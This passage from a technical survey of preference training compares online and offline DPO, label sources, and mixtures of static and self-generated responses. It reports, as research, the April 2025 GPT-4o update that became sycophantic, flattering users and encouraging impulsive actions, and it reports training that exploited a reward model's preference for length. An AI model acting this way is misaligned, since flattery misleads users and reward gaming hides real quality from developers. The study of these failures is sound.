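$$\pi_T(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

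which is the policy that a single round would produce with $\beta/T$ in place of $\beta$. Three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ are therefore equivalent to one round at 0.033. For rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible density ratio rises from $5\times10^8$ to about $10^{26}$. Resetting the reference policy thus removes much of the protection against reward errors, unless new labels correct those errors between rounds.

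*TPMM-DPO* (2026) runs three rounds of DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Between rounds, it merges the weights of the current and earlier policies and uses the merged model as the next reference.

### From weekly batches to labels at every step

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early large test of the loop, with weekly updates. They had noticed that their preference models (their name for reward models) became less reliable at high scores, and suspected that the data contained too few high-scoring responses. A policy trained to score well would produce more of them. Each round, they combined the new comparisons with the old ones and trained new preference models and policies. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, they gave crowdworkers several snapshots at once to talk to, taken from different stages of training.

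Their best evidence is an experiment that compared two policies whose preference models were trained on equal numbers of labels. The first preference model used about 44,000 comparisons from the early models. The second used comparisons split evenly between the early models, the system that selected among several drafts, and the online policies. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The gain therefore came from which responses people had judged. But only a third of the second dataset came from the online policies and another third came from the selected drafts, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

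Meta used the loop on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 1.4 million comparisons, which annotators supplied in weekly batches. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two variants of the model. Before each new round of tuning, Meta collected comparisons on the latest model's responses to keep the reward model accurate on them.

Relying on fresh data can make a model worse at some tasks, as happened with the third of Llama 2's five successive chat models. Up to then, Meta had sampled several responses per prompt from the preceding version and trained the next version to imitate the one with the highest reward. The third version was better overall but worse at writing rhyming poems. For later versions, Meta added the best samples from all earlier versions. It says this fixed the problem but gives no figures.

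Llama 3 went through six rounds. Annotators compared responses from two different models and could then edit the better one, or ask the model to improve it. Some prompts therefore have three ranked responses, including one that no model would have produced unaided. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computation and did better, especially at following instructions. In both projects, the amount of data and much else changed between rounds, so we can't tell from the progress between versions how much the fresh labels contributed.

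Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, used a language model to label new responses at every training step instead of in weekly batches. A small PaLM 2 model generated two responses to each prompt, a large PaLM 2 model selected the better one, and DPO updated the small model. The large model scored each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the scores to cancel any preference for the response shown first. The reference policy remained the original supervised model.

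Human raters then compared this online DPO with ordinary DPO on the static human-labelled pairs:

| Task | Online DPO preferred | Offline DPO preferred | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit summaries | 63.7% | 7.7% | 28.6% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 20.2% | 21.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 3.8% | 35.9% |

These results reflect two changes, because the responses came from the policy itself and the labels came from a strong AI judge instead of people. Guo and colleagues also tested judges of different sizes. When the judge was the same size as the policy, online DPO won only 35.8% of summary comparisons against offline DPO, as scored by Gemini Pro. A medium-sized judge raised this to 46.7%, and the large one to 82.1%. Human raters scored the version with the smallest judge about level with offline DPO, at 3.41 against 3.46 out of 5, so fresh responses with poor labels were no better than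 old responses with human labels.

A frozen reward model was also a poor substitute for the large judge. Guo and colleagues ran online DPO with a reward model trained on AI labels, and the resulting policy won fewer than 30% of comparisons against a policy trained on the judge's direct labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) found a smaller difference in the same direction. Human annotators preferred the trained policy's summaries to the supervised model's 74% of the time when the policy was trained on a language model's direct scores, and 68% of the time when it was trained with a reward model that had learned from AI labels. Staleness may explain part of both gaps, but a reward model also loses some of the judge's accuracy when it learns to copy the judge.

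More recent systems combine this loop with other kinds of training. Zhao and colleagues describe a shift towards multi-stage pipelines that combine offline examples, preference training, online reinforcement learning and automatic checkers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT within about a year. Each involved new supervised training, then reinforcement learning with several reward signals.

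*CAFE* (2026) applies a mixed schedule to an agent that searches for information. Each of the five rounds has 100 steps of online reinforcement learning and one preference update on pairs from the agent's own runs. The preference update uses half the learning rate of the online stage and makes a single pass over the pairs, to avoid undoing what the agent has just learned.

### How often responses need refreshing

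Fully online training is awkward to run because each update has to wait for new responses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how much performance is lost when the responses come from a model that is updated less often. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on responses generated by another, and copied the trained weights to the generator after every $s$ training steps. Online training has $s = 1$, while in offline training the generator is never updated.

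The experiment had separate runs for mathematics and chat. In mathematics, a program checked each answer against an answer key, and each preference pair combined a random correct response with a random incorrect one. In chat, a fixed reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored several responses to each of 1,000 real user prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became the pair.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
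| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | not run | not run | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

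The first two columns give accuracy on mathematics problems. The others give chat scores, with GPT-4-1106 as the judge for AlpacaEval and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard.

Offline DPO achieved about half of the online improvement on Math500 and AlpacaEval. In mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps was as good as refreshing every step, with differences within the standard errors. In chat, refreshing every 10 steps ($s = 10$) almost matched online DPO on AlpacaEval, but on Arena-Hard it was more than seven points behind with GPT-4o as the judge and less than two points behind with GPT-4-1106.

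None of these runs used new human judgments. The answer key and the reward model stayed the same, and the offline responses came from the model that training started with. The gap between offline and online DPO is therefore evidence about the effect of stale responses, not of new human labels or responses from another source.

The chat runs give a cleaner comparison because they all kept the original reference policy, whereas the semi-online and online DPO runs in mathematics reset it whenever they refreshed the generator. Without those resets, online DPO in mathematics was more likely to collapse into very short answers. Short answers were more often correct at the start of training, and unstable training could exaggerate this pattern.

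Lanchantin and colleagues left out chat training at $s = 100$ because it was too unstable. One likely reason is repetition. Each batch held 32 of the 1,000 prompts, so the policy would have trained on each prompt about three times before a refresh. In mathematics, 100 steps covered only 6,400 of more than 250,000 problems. The chat runs also used a $\beta$ of 0.01 instead of 0.1, which let the policy move further from the reference.

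Training could still exploit the fixed scorer, Athene-RM-8B. Chat responses grew longer during online and semi-online training because this reward model tends to give longer responses higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues selected checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward, and AlpacaEval's win rates also adjust for length, but all of the chat scores came from AI judges.

Likelihood displacement was not a serious problem in the mathematics runs. The log-probabilities of the chosen responses did not fall much, and adding a supervised loss on those responses did not help.

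Fresh responses did not make up for types of prompt missing from the training data. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Online DPO on mathematics prompts alone raised the AlpacaEval score only from 32.0 to 36.2, this time with GPT-4o as the judge. Training on both types together raised the Math500 score to 57.3 and the AlpacaEval score to 65.6.

Semi-online training saves time because the generator can write all the responses for the next $s$ steps in parallel. How much time depends on the implementation, but the saving should matter most for large models and for agents whose tasks take a long time.

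### Where the labels come from

| Source | Cost | Delay | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid annotators | Working time for every pair | Often a week or more per batch | Disagreement over close pairs, and a narrow group of people |
| AI judge | A run of a large model for every pair | Seconds | Preference for long answers and for text like its own |
| Reward model | A short run of a smaller model for every response | Almost none | Wrong scores on new kinds of response |
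| Users | No fee, but the model must already be in use | Until enough people have rated it | Preference for answers that please them at the time |
| The policy itself | No second model | Seconds | The same blind spots as the policy |

Human labels become harder to learn from as a policy improves. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model matched annotators' choices on 80.7% of helpfulness pairs where they rated one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% of near-ties. The annotators also agreed less with each other on close pairs. In Anthropic's project, the final preference model was 74% accurate on comparisons from the early models and 67% on those from the online policies. Later rounds probably need more labels for the same improvement.

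An AI judge avoids the wait for human labels, and a developer can change what it rewards by rewriting its instructions. Guo and colleagues instructed their judge to prefer helpful but very short answers, and average length fell from about 120 tokens to 40. This also lowered human quality ratings from 4.08 to 3.26, slightly above the supervised model's 3.19. They estimate that a visible change in a model's behaviour took about 2,000 steps and 256,000 samples. An AI judge can label that many samples, but it is far too many for one user who wants a personal model.

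A policy may be able to label its own responses usefully, because judging a response can be easier than writing one. In one experiment in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the labeller and the starting policy were the same model, and training still improved the policy. Guo and colleagues point out that self-labelling limits the labeller to the size of the policy, and their results with small judges suggest that the labeller's size matters.

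Developers can also combine an expensive source of feedback with a cheap one. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 learns to write plans for alignment research experiments, and another copy of Haiku scores them. Claude Opus 4.5, standing in for a scarce human expert, writes detailed comments on a limited number of plans, and the scoring model uses these comments to improve its later scores. A written comment can explain what was wrong with a plan, which a preference label can't do. Because Opus replaces human experts, the experiment leaves out their disagreements and mistakes.

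### User ratings and the April 2025 GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o shows that training on user ratings can push a model in a bad direction, even though their coverage seems ideal. The prompts and labels come from the model's actual users, and the responses come from the deployed model.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

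Among other changes, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI, this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company thinks this probably amplified the problem. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback.

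Changes other than the ratings may also have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI had changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removes one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the increase in sycophancy came from the ratings.

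A modest change in weights could have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 1 point lower than a frank one, while user ratings score it 2 points higher. If the ratings have a weight of $w$ and the main reward has a weight of $1-w$, the flattering answer's combined score relative to the frank one is $3w - 1$. The frank answer therefore scores higher when $w$ is 30%, but the flattering answer scores higher when $w$ is 35%, although neither signal has changed.

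OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before release. Its offline evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. Such trials also rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they were unlikely to expose a bias that the ratings had introduced.

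### Responses the policy never samples

Even with perfect labels, the loop provides no direct information about responses the policy never generates. Updates can still make such a response more likely by generalising from similar ones, as in the earlier examples with shared features. Otherwise, the policy has to produce the response by chance before anyone can label it.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that chance can be very slow. Their example has two possible responses, and online DPO collects one labelled pair per round. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, they construct a reference policy with which online DPO can remain at least an eighth of a reward point below the best policy for

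$$T = \tfrac12\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{8\beta}\Big)$$

rounds. This happens with a fixed probability that doesn't shrink as $\beta$ does. At $\beta = 0.05$ the formula gives only six rounds, but at 0.01 it gives about 134,000, and at 0.005 about 36 billion.

The difficulty arises because the objective can favour responses that the policy rarely samples. Suppose the reference policy writes an excellent response once in a million attempts. At $\beta = 0.01$, moving all the probability to that response incurs a KL penalty of $0.01 \times \ln 10^6$, or about 0.14 reward points. The move improves the objective if the response is more than 0.14 points better than the usual one. Yet 100,000 pairs from the reference policy have only an 18% chance of including it. In the two-response example, any pair without it contains the usual response twice, so comparing them provides no information about which response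 is better.

Xie and colleagues stress that this problem is separate from the usual comparison between offline and online training. PPO and online DPO sample from the current policy, yet both can fail here.

Training may also reduce the chance of finding new responses. Lanchantin and colleagues found that the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how varied the policy's choices are, fell sharply in online and semi-online training on mathematics. They tried adding a reward for higher entropy, but couldn't keep the entropy stable.

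Exploratory preference optimization (XPO, a different method from the earlier χPO) gives the policy a reason to try something new. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes the other. After a labeller compares them, XPO minimises the DPO loss on all the pairs so far plus

$$\alpha\sum_{i}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is the reference policy's response in round $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. Minimising this term makes the reference policy's usual responses less likely, so probability moves to other responses.

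With a static dataset, this would be likely to cause leakage. The supervised term that Liu and colleagues added to DPO does roughly the opposite, because it raises the probability of known good responses. XPO can use optimism because it collects new labels during training. If an unfamiliar response is bad, the next labels will show this, and the DPO loss will then penalise it. Pessimism therefore suits developers who can't collect more labels, though optimism can help when new labels are available.

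Xie and colleagues prove that XPO approaches the best policy even when the starting model has poor coverage, without the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$. The proof assumes limits on how hard the space of responses is to explore. In their small experiment, XPO matched other versions of DPO with much less preference data, but they describe this evidence as preliminary. The change to the loss is easy to make. The main drawback is that some labels go to strange responses that turn out to be worthless, which would be a serious problem if the labellers were real users.

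### Choosing which pairs to label

A developer can also generate many responses and ask for labels only on the most informative pairs. In the four-response example from Huang and colleagues, 25 targeted comparisons between the two rare responses could replace around 500,000 randomly sampled pairs.

Developers already use simple forms of selection. Meta takes the two responses in each comparison from different models to make them more varied. It also gave Llama 3's annotators harder prompts as the model improved, to target its weak areas. Lanchantin and colleagues pick the highest- and lowest-scoring responses from a group, which guarantees some contrast if the scores are right.

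Unless developers select which pairs to label, many labels may carry little information about the property that matters. In Llama 2's safety data, only 18% of the pairs contained one safe and one unsafe response. Both responses were safe in 47% of pairs and unsafe in 35%. For Llama 3, Meta discarded pairs whose responses annotators had rated as close, but only after paying for those labels.

Labelling the pairs about which the reward model is least certain can waste labels. A predicted preference near 50% can mean that the model has too little data, in which case more labels help, or that the two responses are about equally good, in which case more labels are largely wasted. Training several reward models can help distinguish these cases, since their predictions tend to differ when data are scarce and to all fall near 50% when the responses are close in quality. This requires more computation,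 and models trained on the same data can still make the same mistake.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) uses posterior sampling instead. The method starts from offline preferences and tracks which reward functions are plausible given the data. It repeatedly draws one at random, takes the action that would be best if that function were correct, and learns from the result. It therefore tries actions that might be excellent and soon stops trying clearly bad ones. It also estimates each rater's competence so that it can give less weight to unreliable offline labels.

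Agnihotri reports much smaller losses during learning than with methods that lack this warm start. But the result is for a linear bandit, where reward is a weighted sum of known features and the learner picks from a given set of options. A language model has no such set, so a developer would first have to generate enough candidates to include the informative ones. If the policy writes a useful response only once in a million attempts, a few dozen samples almost certainly won't include one, however carefully the developer chooses among them.

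## Mixing static pairs with the model's own responses

A static dataset may contain responses that the policy would almost never write, because a person or another model wrote them. A developer who switches entirely to the policy's own responses loses these. In most of the experiments below, the model wrote its "own" responses before a round of training, and they stayed fixed during that round.

### Half from each source

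*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) took half of the preference pairs from a static dataset and half from the model's own responses, then trained on all of them with the ordinary DPO loss. The same 27-billion-parameter reward model labelled both halves, and every method received the same number of pairs. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for two starting models and two datasets (HelpSteer2 is another public preference dataset).

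| Training | Tulu-3-8B-SFT, UltraFeedback | Tulu-3-8B-SFT, HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.52 | 8.52 | 24.36 | 24.36 |
| DPO, static pairs | 14.23 | 14.74 | 27.87 | 24.81 |
| DPO, own responses | 15.17 | 15.26 | 27.28 | 25.09 |
| HyPO | 18.11 | 18.19 | 27.91 | 27.15 |
| DPO, half of each | 20.64 | 21.11 | 29.41 | 29.12 |

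The mixture came first in every column, ahead even of HyPO, which uses fresh responses only for its KL penalty. But the gain depended heavily on the starting model. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 6.03 points over using a single source, matches the Tulu results alone, and the average for Llama is 3.0. With Llama on UltraFeedback, the mixture beat static pairs by 1.5 points, which is about the sampling error of a single win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. Meta had already put the Llama model through preference training, so it may have had less room to improve.

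The two sources seemed to help with different tasks. Li and Khashabi sorted AlpacaEval's prompts by type and found that Llama did better when trained on its own responses for mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0). Static pairs were better for creative writing (by 2.9 points) and personal recommendations (by 3.3). Longer answers didn't explain the pattern. However, the benchmark is small, and each category includes only some of its prompts. In a category of 50 prompts, a three-point difference would be one or two answers. Also, the mathematics score measures an AI judge's preference rather than correctness.

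The mixture may have succeeded because UltraFeedback's responses come from many models and are therefore more varied. To test this, Li and Khashabi tried to make Llama's own responses more varied. Raising the sampling temperature to 2 or 3 didn't help, and asking the model for a different answer each time lowered the win rate to 21.4%. The responses became more varied but worse, with an average reward between −9.4 and −10.8, compared with −3.4 for the mixture. The static half may therefore have contributed better responses as well as more varied ones.

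Other tests also suggest that quality matters. When Li and Khashabi kept only part of UltraFeedback, choosing the pairs with the highest total reward usually worked better than choosing those with the largest reward gap, the least similar responses, or the highest probability under the model. Choosing by probability is a direct attempt to make static data look more on-policy. Mixing the best 40% of UltraFeedback with an equal amount of the model's own data improved results further. With the total amount of data fixed, an even split worked better than the other ratios they tried.

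### Which source should come first

Instead of mixing the sources, a developer can use one after the other. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* reports two rounds of DPO in all four possible orders. In each round, own responses came from the model as it stood at the start of that round. PairRM, a ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled all the pairs. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

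| Data used | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Static | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| Own | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| Static, then static | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Static, then own | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| Own, then static | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| Own, then own | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained 9.45 points from its own responses and 3.14 from static pairs. Zephyr, which had received only supervised training until then, gained 5.58 points from its own responses and 12.65 from static pairs. After Zephyr had trained on static pairs, its own responses became the better source. Training in that order took it to 33.28%, compared with 22.22% in the reverse order.

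The paper's proposed explanation divides preference training into two stages. In the first, called preference injection, the model has learned little about the labeller's preferences and its own samples rarely include a good example, so it needs varied data. In the second, called preference fine-tuning, it can already write good responses and benefits most from comparisons between high-quality ones.

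A further experiment with Zephyr was meant to separate the effect of these properties from the effect of which model wrote the responses. It used pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which are off-policy for Zephyr but of higher quality than UltraFeedback's and, by the crude measure described earlier, less varied. In the first round, these pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as its own responses did. After a round on static data, they raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more static data and 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses. Another model's responses therefore provided much of the second-round benefit. Without the adjustment for length, Llama's responses did as well as Zephyr's own (37.0% and 36.9%).

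The paper also offers a test of which stage a model is in:

1. Take a set of prompts with two static responses each, and have the current model write two more.
2. Ask the labeller to compare each of the model's responses with each static one, which gives four comparisons per prompt.
3. If the static responses win more often, train on static data. Otherwise, train on the model's own.

With 2,000 prompts, the test takes about 3% as much computation as one pass of DPO over UltraFeedback. In theory, it determines whether the model or the static source ranks responses more like an ideal text distribution, in which a response's probability rises exponentially with its true reward. The theory assumes that each source gives its own responses a higher probability than the other's, which was true in most of the comparisons reported earlier. Under this assumption, the calculation reduces to choosing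 the source whose responses the labeller prefers more often. The test doesn't measure diversity, although diversity is supposed to be what matters in the first stage.

The study also includes Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, and it compares the two sources from three starting points for each of the five models (before training, after training on static data, and after training on its own responses). The test picked the better source in 14 of the 15 cases. However, 12 of these could have been predicted from the model's name alone, because Llama-3 always did better with its own responses, and Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia always did better with static ones. Only Zephyr changed stage, and the test made its one error on Zephyr after training on its own responses, when it won 58% of the comparisons but still gained more from static data.

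The three weaker models also had win rates below 10%, where a difference of a point or two could be chance. With SLiC, the hinge-loss method, Llama-3 did well when trained on static data, but its win rate dropped sharply to 12.7% when it was trained on its own responses, even though the test favoured them.

A more basic doubt is whether the stages are a property of the model. Li and Khashabi trained a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the same UltraFeedback prompts and found no advantage for its own responses (27.3% against 27.9%). They used a much larger labeller and different training settings. According to the paper that describes the stages, a model can be in different stages for different labellers and static datasets. The results from five models and one small AI labeller show that the best source can change during training, but they don't establish two general stages.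 Nobody has run the test with human labels.

### Mixing within a pair

SimpleMix combines pairs from two sources. A developer can also pair the model's own response with one from another source. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with Tulu-3-8B-SFT. For each prompt they collected four of the model's own responses and four from a pool of other models, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored all eight from 0 to 9. They kept the distribution of score gaps the same across the designs they compared.

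Pairing one of the model's own responses with an external response gave the best results. Averaged over the benchmarks, these mixed pairs gave scores 1.38 points higher than pairs of two external responses and 2.56 points higher than pairs of two of the model's own. When He and colleagues built up a full recipe one change at a time, switching to mixed pairs added 0.65 points, about half as much as requiring higher scores for the chosen responses.

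The same mixture can fail badly if one source always wins. These are averages over three benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 16.9:

| Pairs of one own and one external response | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Either can be chosen | 29.4 |
| Own response always chosen | 23.4 |
| External response always chosen | 15.9 |

The last design left the model slightly worse than before training, even though every chosen response had a high score. He et al. suspect that the model learned to recognise the source of a response instead of its quality.

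A result from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps to explain why this would do so much damage. Suppose the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$. If a pair contains $y_1$ and $y_2$, the odds that $y_1$ is the chosen one are

$$\frac{\pi_w(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_l(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_w(y_2\mid x)\,\pi_l(y_1\mid x)}.$$

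DPO fits its margin to the logarithm of these odds. The implicit reward of a response is then $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$, up to a constant, and the policy that minimises the loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Anything more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones becomes more common in the policy, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is raised to the tenth power. Suppose half of the model's own responses begin with a heading and 90% of the external ones do. If the external response is always chosen, the odds of a heading rise by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, and the optimal policy begins nearly every response with one. If the model's own response is always chosen, headings almost disappear. If each source is chosen half the time, regardless of headings, then headings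 are equally common in $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, and their odds stay the same.

Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the example shows why each source's response needs to be the preferred one in some of the mixed pairs. Pairs from a single source avoid this shortcut because the source can't predict the label. Neither Li and Khashabi nor He and colleagues compared mixing sources within pairs with mixing them across pairs, so which is better remains open.

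Refreshing the rejected responses may also remove the shortcut. Pan and colleagues analyse training in which the chosen responses stay fixed while the current policy generates new rejected ones. Early in training, with a small $\beta$, every pair has a weight of about $\beta/2$. The push against the rejected responses then averages to zero because they are the policy's own samples, so the training reduces to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, plus a small KL penalty.

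Their experiment supports this. On UltraFeedback, this form of online DPO reached 37.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 35.8% for supervised training on the same chosen responses. The differences on four other benchmarks were similarly small. There was no collapse like the one in He and colleagues' experiment. A plausible reason is that once the policy has picked up the external style, its new rejected responses have that style too, so style no longer separates them from the chosen ones. But this elaborate procedure then does little more than imitate the chosen responses.

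### Good chosen responses or a clear difference

Most of these results raise the question of whether a model learns from the better response in a pair or from the contrast between the two. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT on different combinations of them. Before this training, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval was 12.7%.

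| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Changing the rejected response moved the win rate by 3 points, while changing the chosen one moved it by 11. In a further comparison, keeping the chosen responses fixed and using worse rejected ones to widen the quality gap between the pair gained at most 1.4 points. Using better chosen responses with a similar gap gained 7 to 9 points.

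Pan and colleagues found that the model's own responses also helped more when the chosen responses were good. They made 10% of the data on-policy by adding rejected responses from the model itself. The win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with good chosen responses, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones. Using 20% was no better than using 10%. Li and Khashabi got their best results with an even split, but Pan and colleagues did not test shares above 20%.

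They conclude that one can't reasonably expect a model to become much better than its chosen responses. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that it can, as long as the rejected responses are worse still. They removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, then used the rest to train two Llama models. The figures are averages over eight benchmarks:

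| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Supervised, weak chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO, weak over weaker responses | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Imitating the weak responses made both models worse, while learning the difference between weak and weaker ones made both slightly better.

The formula for DPO's optimum allows exactly this. Suppose that a model already gives good answers 70% of the time, the source of chosen responses 60%, and the source of rejected responses 40%. Imitating the chosen source would lower the model to 60%. Under DPO with $\beta = 1$, the odds of a good answer rise from 2.33 to

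$$2.33 \times \frac{0.6/0.4}{0.4/0.6} = 5.25,$$

which is 84%. The model ends up better than both of its teachers.

Nothing in the formula guarantees that the improvement is in quality. Geng and colleagues showed this with a deliberately trivial goal, increasing the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 per response. DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the other had two raised this to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the number to 1.1, while training on pairs with three headings on each side left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. No training response had more than three headings, so the increase did not depend on the data covering responses with many headings.

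They also tested pairing a model's own responses with external ones. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter version raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed, the average fell to 63.2. The first result agrees with He and colleagues, who found that always preferring the model's own responses was better than no training, though much worse in their experiment than allowing the preferred response to come from either source.

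The disagreement about chosen responses is partly a matter of degree. Even Pan and colleagues' least favourable combination, low over worst, doubled the starting model's win rate. Geng and colleagues found that the chosen responses can't be much worse than the model's own, and that above this threshold the size of the difference between chosen and rejected responses matters most. The two groups also measured success differently. The quality of the chosen responses had its largest effect on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares whole answers. On grade-school mathematics, Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback models all scored between 78.6% and 80.8%. A developer who cares about how answers read therefore has more reason to pay for excellent chosen responses than one who cares about benchmarks with fixed answers.

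### An exception for safety

For safety training, responses from several models can be a poor choice. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs for the same 10,000 safety-related prompts. They then sent each model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o judge how harmful the answers were. The paper also reports a cruder measure, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. Averaged over the six models, the rates of successful attacks were:

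| Source of the pairs | Judged by GPT-4o | Refusal phrases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o's response chosen, own response rejected | 54% | 77% |
| Larger open model's response chosen, own response rejected | 55% | 85% |
| Original dataset with human labels | 26% | 74% |
| Best and worst from a pool of 11 models | 22% | 36% |
| Best and worst of the model's own responses | 14% | 54% |

The first two rows again use the design in which the chosen response is always external. Training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could tell the chosen responses from the rejected ones nearly perfectly. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned surface features instead of safety. They tried to identify these features by matching the two responses for length, removing stray formatting, and matching the responses for relevance to the prompt, but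 none of these changes lowered the attack rate appreciably.

The labels may explain the damage in the first two rows as much as style does. No judge compared the responses in those rows, so a pair could contain two refusals, or even mark the model's own safe response as worse. Pairs of two refusals did similar damage in Razin and colleagues' experiments. The last two rows are a fairer test of mixing, because a reward model picked the best and worst responses in both.

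The evidence for using a model's own responses over the pool is weaker than the paper suggests. GPT-4o judged own responses safer than the pool for all six models, but for three of them the difference was three percentage points or less on 100 prompts. When safety was measured by counting refusal phrases, the pool did at least as well for every model. An answer can be harmless without a stock refusal, so GPT-4o is probably the better judge, but the advantage of own responses depends on trusting it. The first two designs clearly failed on both measures.

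None of this showed up in general benchmarks, where the choice of data changed average scores by at most two points. These were mainly multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, which are unlikely to detect differences in how a model writes. A developer who used these scores to choose a data mixture would not have seen the effect on safety.

### Published recipes

Open developers have used several of these designs at full scale. The Tulu 3 recipe from 2024 was the standard for some time. As Geng and colleagues describe it, strong models answered 271,000 prompts, GPT-4o scored the answers, and each pair combined the highest-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. The scoring alone cost about $10,000.

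Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but replaced the response pairs. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to write every chosen response and the 1.5-billion-parameter version to write every rejected one, without scoring any of them. The resulting model matched Tulu 3's average score on 11 benchmarks, and generating the responses took about 6% as much computation. The pairs include none of the trained model's own responses. They also avoid the worst version of the source shortcut, because the two models that wrote them belong to the same family and differ mainly in ability.

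Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a true mixture, used for a family of small models meant to run on phones and laptops. The developers started with about a million conversations from instruction and preference datasets. For each conversation, they added five responses generated by the supervised model to the one or two already in the data. A jury of language models scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became the preference pair. After filtering, about 700,000 conversations remained.

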